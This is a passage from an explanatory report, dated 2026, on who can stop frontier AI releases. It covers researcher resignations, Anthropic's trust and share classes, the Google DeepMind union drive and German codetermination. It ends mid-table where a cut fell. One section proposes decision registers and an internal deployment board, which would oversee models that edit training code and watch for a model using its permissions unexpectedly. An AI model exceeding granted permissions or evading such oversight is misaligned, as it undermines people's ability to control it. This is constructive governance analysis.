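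The objection is stronger when researchers threaten to leave in order to stop something that an elected government has lawfully decided, as some critics said of protests over military contracts. Each person is still free to refuse the work, but when a few dozen people with rare skills all refuse, they can come close to having a veto, and voters cannot remove them. Elected staff representatives would at least have to answer to their colleagues, the lower-paid as much as the famous.

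### Leaving or staying

On 8 October, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There are good reasons to follow this advice. People who leave stop contributing to work they consider reckless, and they stop earning equity that gives them a financial incentive to believe the work is safe. A company also finds it harder to present itself as careful when its safety researchers keep resigning.

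The case for staying is that if the ten most worried people on a safety team of 40 resign, the company still tests its models, but the people running the tests are less likely to object to a release. Those who leave also can't see new systems, so their warnings go out of date. Outside evaluators cannot easily replace them, because evaluators need insiders to find the right records and explain them, as Korbak did for METR and Redwood Research.

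Bengio's readers also had nothing like the Microsoft job offers that made the 2023 resignation threat credible. Most would have to resign one at a time, and companies would fill each post before the next became vacant.

Whether to resign depends a good deal on the job. A pretraining researcher like Coxon makes models more capable, so one who thinks the race is reckless does harm by staying, unless they can change the company's direction. A safety researcher with access to unreleased models may do more good inside, provided they can report problems to someone able to act on them. Both could decide in advance what would make them leave, such as a manager suppressing a test result or forbidding contact with outside evaluators. Without such a limit, they can easily keep finding reasons to stay, especially if they have shares that haven't vested.

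## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and staff

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, colleagues could back it in public, but they could not vote out the company's directors. A small group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the power to choose most of those directors. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and it created other new kinds of share for its founders and employees. Who can stop an Anthropic model depends partly on the rights attached to each kind of share.

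### How the trust works

In a public benefit corporation, directors who put the public purpose ahead of profit may lose their seats if shareholders elect them. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The trust shields most of the board from shareholders by choosing those directors itself:

1. The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees themselves vote on who joins them.
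2. The trust holds Anthropic's only Class T share. The share has no financial value and no vote on ordinary shareholder business.
3. The trustees use that share to elect and remove certain directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the number would rise gradually. It is now four out of seven.
4. The directors supervise the executives, who run the company. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, pointed out.
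5. Anthropic has to warn the trust before it takes certain steps. They include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

A right to advance notice is weaker than a veto. Suppose Anthropic planned to hand one of its most capable models to another company. The trustees could object, then ask the four directors they elected to vote against the transfer. Those directors owe their duties to the company and might disagree with the trustees. The trustees could replace them, but would need enough notice to appoint new directors and hold a board meeting before the transfer. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Unless the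 trust's unpublished rules contain a separate veto, it would have to do most of this blocking through directors.

By late October the trustees had filled four of their five seats. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke once chaired the US Federal Reserve. The newest member, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). None of the four sat on Anthropic's board, whereas most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board they supervise.

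### A majority with an empty chair

Before the share sale, three groups chose the directors for Anthropic's seven board seats. Holders of common stock elected two, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The trust appointed directors to the other four seats. Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, held three of them. Jay Kreps had resigned from the fourth in May, and it was still empty on 7 October.

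The vacancy left the board with six directors, so the trust's three could no longer outvote the other three, and loops found that the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the trust's directors had wanted to delay a model in September and the others had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei would probably have decided, although the board was supposed to be supervising him. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

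The trust therefore had less practical power for several months than its formal rights suggested, at least partly through its own doing. Its main power is to appoint directors, and it gave up a lot of that power while it left a seat empty. It may have had a good reason for the delay, such as a careful search for a candidate before the company went public.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, set out five classes of stock.

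| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of all votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
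| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The governance terms had barely changed by 17 November, when Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Trading began two days later.

Shareholders had to approve the founders' special share, and Anthropic was asking them to do so in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The change left the trust with four seats but altered who fills the other three. All holders of voting stock now elect those three directors together, and the founders' share outweighs everyone else's. Outside investors lost the one seat they had filled by themselves.

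The founders' voting majority does not depend on how much of the company they own, so they would keep it even if Anthropic issued billions of new shares or each founder gave away nearly all of their stock. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, put their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each. At the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic expected to charge, a founder who kept the pledge would still have more than $3 billion in stock. Founders therefore have less reason than most large shareholders to chase a higher share price, but unlike the trustees, they still have a financial stake in it.

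Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to vote their single share, so four of them can control its 50.1 per cent of the votes. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders divided 60 to 40 on a proposal, so would the founders' share. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could therefore still control a majority of the company's votes.

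Technology founders often keep control like this. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that such companies had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These figures suggest that investors do not necessarily lose by giving founders control, but they do not measure whether founders use their freedom to protect the public.

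### What public shareholders can decide

Anthropic offered the public 825 million shares, roughly 5 per cent of the company, but the buyers can decide very little. The company warned investors that Class A holders will generally not affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". For example, if the founders supported a director, they would win even if every Class A holder outside their group voted against that director.

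Public investors' votes would matter if the founders could not agree among themselves, or after the founders' share lapsed. Once it lapsed, public investors could help elect three directors, and the trust would keep its four seats. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains. Someone who bought most of the Class A stock would therefore need several yearly elections to fill the three seats the trust does not control.

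Going public made it easier for shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders who sue a private company on these grounds must together own at least 2 per cent of its shares, which at Anthropic would have cost more than $20 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, and a few well-paid engineers could probably meet that threshold together. Winning would be much harder. If the directors were informed and disinterested, courts accept the balance they struck unless no person of sound judgement would approve it.

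### Who could overrule the trust

Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's control before the company went public, and treated this as an important difference from OpenAI, whose investors cannot dismiss the Foundation. But loops did not find this power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several other classes consented. Any power to override the trust had to come from the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

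The trust's power to choose directors is plausibly set out in the certificate, because Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on any change to the certificate that would weaken its rights. The founders could not then cancel that power with their 50.1 per cent alone.

An early report put the supermajority at 85 per cent. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Both claims could be correct if they describe different rules at different times, but the arithmetic makes them hard to combine into one rule.

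If ending the trust took 85 per cent of all general votes, the founders would need 34.9 points on top of the 50.1 from the founders' share. Class A holders have the other 49.9 points, so the founders would have to win about 70 per cent of the Class A votes. The founders' own Class A stock is roughly a tenth of the company, and somewhat more of Class A because partners such as Amazon hold non-voting shares. Employees would have to own well over half of Class A to make up the difference, which is very unlikely in a company that has raised $141 billion from investors.

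The founders would also have a veto under that rule, since nobody could reach 85 per cent without them. Any group of investors holding just over 30 per cent of Class A would have one too.

If the threshold applied only to Class A, the founders' special share would not count. Outside investors could then end the trust over the founders' objections, as long as founders and employees who opposed them held less than 15 per cent of Class A.

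Mowshowitz's conclusion fits better with a rule under which the founders' share and the employees' Class E stock would vote separately, and the trust would lose its power if both groups approved. Employees would not need to own much of the company, because their votes would be counted as a separate class. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on specified protections, which suggests that employees' consent has some effect.

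| Possible rule for overruling the trust | Founders alone | Founders with employees | Other investors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of general votes | Enough | Enough | Too few |
| 85 per cent of general votes | Too few | Enough only with about 70 per cent of Class A | Too few |
| 85 per cent of Class A votes | Too few | Enough only with 85 per cent of Class A | Enough only with 85 per cent of Class A |
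| Separate approval by Classes E and F | Too few | Enough | No vote |

The last row matches Mowshowitz's reading, which makes such a rule more likely but does not prove that it exists. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, wrote more generally that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among various parties. The 85 per cent figure is a poor guide to the present arrangement because it predates the founders' and employees' shares.

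If the trust lost its power and its four seats passed to the general vote, the founders could elect all seven directors. Anthropic has planned for changes to the Class T stock, and KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of that stock. But the founders would be choosing the directors who interpret that purpose.

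### What employees can vote on

Anthropic's employees can vote only as shareholders. Those with Class A stock have one vote per share, but because of the founders' majority, even a large holding has almost no effect on the election of directors.

Class E is more interesting for workplace democracy. Employees receive it because they work at Anthropic, and it has no financial value. If each employee has the same number of Class E votes, the arrangement meets the standard of equality better than any ordinary share scheme. Contractors would still have no say, nor would former employees if they had to give up the stock when they left. A bigger weakness is the limited list of subjects employees can vote on. Their role is closer to that of citizens who vote on constitutional amendments but never choose a government, because they do not use Class E to elect a director, approve a release or divide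 computing power between products and research.

A say over the trust's future could still be valuable. If the founders needed employees' approval to remove the trust, employees could protect it by insisting on hearing the trustees' side before a vote and by refusing to give up the trust for a higher share price.

The events at OpenAI suggest that they might not. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and Anthropic's staff sided with him, as OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023. Under the rule that Mowshowitz's reading implies, Anthropic's staff would have a formal right to help the founders overrule the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board.

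A secret vote by employees who had heard both sides would be more democratic than a signed letter. It could also leave the public less protected, because Anthropic's trust exists partly to resist decisions that employees and founders both profit from.

### Five people without shares

The best argument for the trust is that its members lose no money by turning down a profitable launch, whereas employees, founders and investors all own stock whose price may depend on it. Trustees also need not worry about the next quarter's revenue, and their Class T share does not expire. They can appoint directors who will accept lower profits now in return for less risk in ten years.

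One-year terms fit awkwardly with that long horizon. A trustee who annoys the others can lose the seat within months if they don't renew the term. Short terms make it easier to remove a trustee who stops paying attention, but the other trustees make that decision, and they may prefer to avoid disagreement.

Self-appointment also affects whom the trust represents. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Because trustees choose their successors, the founders' preferences could last for a long time without further action by the founders.

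The trustees' expertise is also open to question. Anthropic wants them to know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four members in October had impressive careers in global health, security policy, economics and physics, but none in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body. This need not make the trust ineffective, since trustees mainly choose directors, and a former central banker may be good at telling whether an executive is hiding bad news. But they would need independent technical advice to judge whether a director had been too lenient about a dangerous model.

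Secrecy makes all of this harder to assess. In early October loops asked Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that the trust appeared to be party to. The voting agreement could be as important as the trust agreement, because it might commit the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The good reasons a company can have for keeping a commercial contract private do not apply well to rules about who controls technology that the company considers a possible danger to humanity.

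The trustees also have little accountability to outsiders. Their fellow trustees can refuse to renew them, and a large enough group of shareholders may be able to end the trust. Shareholders, whom the trust restrains, could therefore be the only outsiders with power over the trustees. The trust exists for the public's long-term benefit, but the public cannot remove trustees.

Anthropic could correct some of this without giving up the trust. Employees could elect one of the five trustees, and a randomly chosen panel of citizens could pick another. The staff trustee could not own Anthropic stock, which would rule out most current employees but not an outside expert they trusted. These two trustees could not outvote the other three, but they could learn what the other trustees knew, argue for a different director and explain their votes to the people who chose them.

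### Recording who can stop a model

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the trustees have ever changed a release. Their publicly known acts are mostly appointments, such as those of Hastings and Narasimhan. An appointment may influence many later decisions, but it does not prove that a trustee delayed a model or made it safer. The lack of a known case is little evidence that the trustees have never intervened, since the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public only through testimony in a lawsuit.

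Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argued that the filing shows who can pause a release, and that investors should test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Frazier had not seen any explicit rule that such a decision must go to the board. These views are compatible, because Delaware law puts a company's business under its board's direction whether or not such a rule exists. A majority of Anthropic's directors can therefore order the executives not to release a model, but they cannot use that power if they learn of the problem only after customers have the model.

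The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which serves a similar purpose to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, left the decision on models near a danger threshold to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust, but they did not need the trustees' consent.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, put the general problem briefly: Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", as Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, wrote after the filing. *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) proposes two simple pieces of such machinery, a governance map and a decision register. The map identifies who holds which powers. For an Anthropic release, it might look like this:

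| Who | What they can do before a release | What could make this ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Approve the model or hold it back | Pressure from competitors and customers |
| Board | Order the executives to wait, or replace the chief executive | Hearing about the problem too late |
| Trustees | Replace up to four directors | A slow search for new ones |
| Founders together | Choose the other three directors | Four votes on the board against three |
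| Public shareholders | Complain, sell their shares or sue | The founders' majority and deferential courts |
| Employees | Object, report a danger or refuse to do the work | Fear of losing their jobs |

A map like this makes it harder for a company to advertise a power that nobody can use in time. But it would be out of date whenever a director resigned. During the summer of 2026, a map that gave the trust four directors would have correctly shown how many it had the right to elect, but not how many votes those directors had on the board.

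A decision register would record how people used their powers. Suppose a test on a Monday shows that a new model can break into well-defended networks, and Anthropic wants to release it on Friday. The entry could contain the test result, the name of the person who approved the release, any objections, and when the board and trustees learned of the danger. If they learned of it on Friday morning, readers could see that they had little real chance to use their power to intervene. If OpenAI had kept such a register, investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have checked whether its safety committee knew about the suspicious activity before tests resumed.

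Publishing every entry immediately would be reckless, since some would describe ways to misuse a model. The company could give the full register to its directors, trustees and outside evaluators, then publish a summary after fixing the problems it describes. Executives might leave out embarrassing objections, so employees would need to be able to add their own entries and see whether someone had altered them. The register would also need to record decisions not to release a model, because otherwise a committee that had stopped dangerous releases would appear to have done nothing.

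Even a complete register of releases would omit models that a company uses only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes an internal deployment board to oversee such use. This oversight is especially relevant to Anthropic because it plans to automate AI research, and the models doing that research may be more capable than any it sells. The examples loops gives of advance notice to the trust concern transfers of models and shares, and using an unreleased model on Anthropic's own computers would involve neither.

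A research team might ask the internal board to let a new model edit training code and start experiments by itself. The board could allow the model to edit the code but require a person to approve each experiment. After a month, the board could look at the records and extend or withdraw the permission. Reviewing every small task would halt research, so the board would need to concentrate on new models and on permissions that give a model much more freedom.

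The internal board's independence would depend on who appointed it. If the chief executive chose all its members and could overrule them, it would have the same weakness as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's board of directors already has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. They could appoint the internal board and hear its appeals. Employees who work with the models every day would often be the first to notice a model using its permissions in unexpected ways, so they could elect one or two of the internal board's members. If the chief executive overruled a decision to stop, the company could be required to tell the trustees the same day, while they still had time to act through the directors.

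## The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no body like Anthropic's trust. It belongs to Google, and two founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Some DeepMind staff in London want a say through union recognition instead. When an employer recognises a union, voluntarily or because the law requires it, the union bargains for a defined group of staff. On 12 November 2026 two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that can impose recognition on employers in Britain.

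### Promises about military work

When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, Google agreed to keep the technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board, whose members it never publicly named. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent, partly because they did not think a single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. Google therefore kept the right to refuse contracts, which a separate legal status might have given to someone at DeepMind.

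Google's staff had more success in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. The principles still allowed other work for armed forces, such as cybersecurity.

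In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on applying the principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the whole council nine days after announcing it. Staff had again changed a company decision, but neither they nor any outsiders had gained a lasting role in making future decisions.

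Google had written the principles itself, so it could change them, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons. The removal started the union drive, according to WIRED reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). By April 2025, about 300 London staff had sought to join the Communication Workers Union, the Financial Times reported.

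### Lobbying from inside

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher there, describes several months of lobbying. It began with concern about Google's links to US immigration enforcement, which Turner raised with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. After the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic, Turner also tried to persuade well-known researchers at a conference, including Yoshua Bengio, to speak out, and worked to make it harder internally for Google to sign its own Pentagon deal.

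Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. Turner had lunch with Dean, then messaged the chief executive. Turner had also written a proposal for limits and oversight rules in government AI contracts. Experts in military and surveillance law had reviewed the proposal, but Turner says nobody at Google evaluated it. The company quietly signed the deal. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said afterwards that the company's AI principles had not changed.

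This is one participant's account, and Turner anticipates some objections to it. The executives may have been saving their influence for another dispute, or the Pentagon might have rejected Turner's limits anyway. A rejection would have forced Google to choose between the limits and the contract, as Turner wanted. Turner got lunch with the chief scientist, which few employees can do, and brought a detailed proposal, but no rule obliged anyone to answer it.

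Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider defended the deal in April, telling The New York Times that the company still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This is weaker than the old pledge, which ruled out weapons even with human oversight.

### The request and the talks

Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that more than 600 Google staff signed an open letter amid the backlash over military work. On 5 May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) asked Google to recognise it and the union Unite. The CWU's members at DeepMind had voted 98 per cent in favour of the request. Only members voted, so the figure does not measure support among the whole staff.

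The campaign's aims go beyond pay. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes the CWU as seeking to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. Staff also want an independent ethics body and the right of each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, an unnamed DeepMind employee adds a demand for assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

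Google replied on 19 May, the last of the ten working days the procedure allows. It declined to recognise the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", a spokesperson said in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). But it agreed to talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. The offer delayed any move to force recognition by at least 20 working days, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). Nearly six months passed before the unions applied to the committee.

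The two sides disagree about what went wrong. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, replied that the company had acted in good faith from the start and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those opposed. Both accounts could be accurate, because Google had no duty to bargain at this stage and could attend meetings and listen without conceding anything.

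### Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October while the unions still had no agreement. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she began to question her role after learning about Project Nimbus, which supplies AI tools to Israel's military. The day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday.

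Liguori, who had taken part in the union campaign, also published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers when she left. The contract barred them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. OpenAI had dropped a similar restriction in 2024 after a public outcry. Google responded by promising easier terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). It was also looking to amend existing contracts, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

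British whistleblowing law already overrides such a clause when a worker properly reports lawbreaking or a danger to safety. It does not protect a worker who speaks out only because they think a lawful military contract is wrong, as many of the DeepMind campaigners want to do. Through publicity, Liguori won a clearer concession within weeks than the union had won in months of talks, but it covered what staff may say about Google's contracts, not whether Google signs them.

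### How the committee tests support

The unions applied under rules that had recently become easier to satisfy. Until April 2026, a union had to show, usually with a petition, that most workers in its proposed group were likely to support recognition. To win a ballot, it then needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 per cent of the group. The government abolished the likely-support test and the 40 per cent threshold on 6 April, as it announced in *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026).

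According to *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications received from 30 October 2026, the main steps are now:

1. The union shows that at least 10 per cent of the workers in its proposed group are members. If Google disputes the figure, an official compares the union's list of members with Google's list of staff, and neither side sees the other's list.
2. The union and the employer have 20 working days to agree on the group, known as the bargaining unit. If they fail, the committee decides.
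3. If more than half the group are union members, the committee normally grants recognition without a ballot. It must still hold one if, for example, it has credible evidence that a significant number of members do not want the union to bargain for them.
4. Otherwise, workers vote in a secret ballot run by an independent organisation. The union wins with a majority of the votes cast.
5. The two sides agree on a method of bargaining, or the committee imposes one.

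The CWU can probably meet the membership test if most of the 300 people who sought to join it in 2025 are still members. All the later figures depend on the size of the group.

| Workers in the group | Members needed to apply | Votes needed if half the group take part | Votes needed under the old 40 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 251 | 400 |
| 1,200 | 120 | 301 | 480 |
| 7,000 | 700 | 1,751 | 2,800 |

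The organisers told Steinhorn that they hope more than half the office will vote. If only about half do, the union could now win with the support of about a quarter of the staff, which would not have been enough under the old rule. Such a win would be valid but awkward, because Google could keep pointing out that three quarters of the staff had not voted for the union.

Google cannot change the result by recruiting, because only people who belonged to the group on the day the committee received the application, and who still belong to it, may vote. This closes the hiring loophole in the earlier example of staff voting on a lab's computing power. Each side still loses the votes of supporters who resign, so the unions could not have had Liguori's vote.

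If every stage took its full standard time, the ballot would close around the end of February 2027. The committee can extend most stages, and an early agreement on the group would shorten the process. On 1 December staff were still waiting for the vote.

### A thousand staff or twelve hundred

Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. WIRED reported roughly 1,000 staff "in product-focused roles", while Steinhorn said 1,200 employees in London. Earlier, the CWU had referred to more than 1,000 and Computer Weekly to at least 1,000.

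The figures of 1,200 and 1,000 most likely differ because the first is the size of the London office and the second is the narrower group in the application. Steinhorn uses 1,200 for both, describing a "1,200 person office" and a union that would negotiate for 1,200 people. The difference could also be due to rounding. The committee will have an exact number because Google has to give it a list of everyone in the proposed group.

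If the application covers only product roles, it would exclude some researchers, possibly including people who study the long-term risks of AI. They could still join a union, as anyone at DeepMind can, but it would not bargain for them. This is another case of the boundary problem, and here a tribunal, the committee, decides who is included. It must give priority to whether a group is "compatible with effective management". It may consider the workers' location, their jobs and both sides' views only as far as these do not conflict with that.

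Google could argue that DeepMind's product staff work too closely with other Google teams to form a separate group. If the committee agreed and chose a group that included all of Google's British staff, more than 7,000 people, the unions would need about 700 members instead of 100, so an application with 300 would fail.

Most employers and unions agree on which workers the union will represent without a ruling, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Annual Report 2025 26* (2026). One exception is the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and whose British staff belong to the same CWU branch as the DeepMind campaigners. Talks there failed over the inclusion of managers, and the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

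A union also cannot apply again for substantially the same group of workers within three years of the committee accepting its earlier application. The CWU and Unite had already brought a case over Google UK, and the committee published the outcome in November 2025 (Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome*). Google could use that case to oppose a new application only if the committee had accepted the earlier one and now considered the two groups substantially the same.

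A third union, Prospect, is recruiting at Google. In November, days after unions gained a legal right of access to workplaces, Google agreed to let Prospect meet staff in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect hopes to win recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. The committee would have to reject two rival applications if they had even one worker in common and each union had 10 per cent of the workers in its own application as members. An agreement between Google and Prospect that covered any DeepMind staff could also block the CWU and Unite if it was reached before the committee accepted their application. Prospect's access deal does not have that effect.

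### What Google would have to negotiate

If recognition were imposed, Google would have to bargain with the union over pay, hours and holidays, and consult it about training. Google would not have to bargain over anything else unless it agreed to. The right to refuse work on ethical grounds, the ethics body and an end to military contracts would therefore need a voluntary agreement.

Google's lawyers have the stronger argument about what staff can negotiate. Steinhorn reports that the company now says staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The unions' own petition to Google's British staff, Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, asked for recognition only on "Pay, Hours & Holidays".

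Even on these three subjects, Google would have to negotiate but not to agree. If the committee imposed a method of bargaining, the union could ask a court to order Google to follow it, and Google would be in contempt if it ignored the order. The court could make managers attend the meetings and answer a pay claim, but it could not make them raise anyone's pay.

The right to refuse is the ethical demand Google could grant most easily, because it concerns an employee's duties more than the company's strategy. If Google agreed to it, an engineer asked to adapt the company's Gemini model for choosing military targets could request other work without losing pay or a promotion, and Google would give the task to someone else. The military contract would continue unless so many people refused that Google could not carry it out. Thirty refusals might be enough in a specialised team of 40.

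Staff could try to win such an agreement by striking. The campaigners have raised the possibility of "research strikes", according to Nolan. But British law protects a strike only if it is mainly about matters such as pay, duties or working conditions, and only after a proper ballot. A dispute over what engineers must work on is more likely to qualify than a demand that Google leave the Pentagon contract. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but added that DeepMind's staff were not close to one.

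### More than a petition

The Google employees who signed the Maven letter in 2018 achieved more against a military contract than the union has so far, and they did it without going to a tribunal. But they had no way to hold Google to the principles it adopted afterwards. If Google had put its weapons pledge into an enforceable agreement with a union, Google would have had to negotiate before removing the pledge. British collective agreements are not usually binding in court, so the union would need to insist on a clause making the agreement binding, or have its terms written into employees' individual contracts.

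Managers must also keep meeting a recognised union. Turner depended on Dean's willingness to have lunch, whereas union representatives could return every year with a mandate from the people who elected them. But while everyone in the group votes on recognition, only union members choose the union's officers, so a union with 300 members could negotiate the pay of 1,000 people. Non-members would have to join to have an equal say.

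British law protects workers who campaign for a union better than workers who petition their employer. From the day the committee accepts an application, Google may not dismiss, discipline or threaten workers to influence the outcome. If Google dismissed a union official for that purpose, the committee could declare the union recognised without a vote. British law also treats dismissal for union membership or activities as automatically unfair. Under such rules, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October would have had a stronger position if they had been organising a union, but the rules would not have excused the breaches OpenAI alleged.

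DeepMind's staff may need this protection less than most workers. The company has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, and worries about losing researchers who are hard to replace. A union could extend some of those researchers' leverage to less sought-after colleagues in the same group. It would not help workers employed by outside firms, such as the contractors who rate Google's AI products.

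The campaign's biggest weakness is that Google, rather than DeepMind, signs the military contracts. Union recognition would give DeepMind's staff no seat on Alphabet's board and no vote on what the board approves. It would also not give them the wider consultation rights that works councils have in some European countries.

Recognition would also cover only staff in the UK. DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe besides London. Alphabet has never recognised the Alphabet Workers Union in the United States for bargaining, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026). If London engineers won the right to refuse a project, Google could move it to California. Staff in every office and at rival companies can sign a petition such as "Pacing the Frontier", but Google has no duty to respond to it.

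### Staff who oppose the union

Hewett's statement confirms that some staff oppose the union but gives neither their number nor their reasons. An engineer may think democracies need the best military AI, a view close to Google's own, and dislike a union that campaigns against it. Someone with a large individual pay package may not want anyone else to negotiate it. A researcher who agrees with the union about the contracts may still doubt that bargaining over holidays is a sensible way to end them.

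The organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind at first argued that unions were not democratic. That is hard to defend when the ballot is secret and every worker in the group has one vote. By that standard, the process is much fairer than OpenAI's staff letter of 2023. A better objection is that workers vote only on whether the union should bargain. Someone could vote yes for higher pay, and the union could then cite the result as support for leaving the Pentagon contract.

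Employees who oppose the unions now have to vote against them, because not voting no longer counts against the unions as it did under the 40 per cent rule. If the unions win, they will bargain for these employees too, who would normally have to wait three years before asking the committee to end the arrangement. If the unions lose, the CWU and Unite cannot apply to represent substantially the same group again until about 2030. The organisers want to settle the matter before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable.

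## Worker directors and works councils required by law

Even if the unions win recognition at Google DeepMind, its staff will have no seat on any board. German law requires a company with 1,200 employees, about as many as work in DeepMind's London office, to let its workers elect a third of its supervisory board. Several European countries have had such codetermination laws for decades, so economists have been able to measure some of their effects.

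### Seats on German boards

Large German companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, pays and can dismiss the executives. It often has to approve large investments too. Workers elect members only to the supervisory board, and their share of the seats depends mainly on the company's size.

| Company | Workers' share of the seats | Who decides if the two sides disagree |
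|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 employees | None, except in some companies registered before 10 August 1994 | Shareholders' side |
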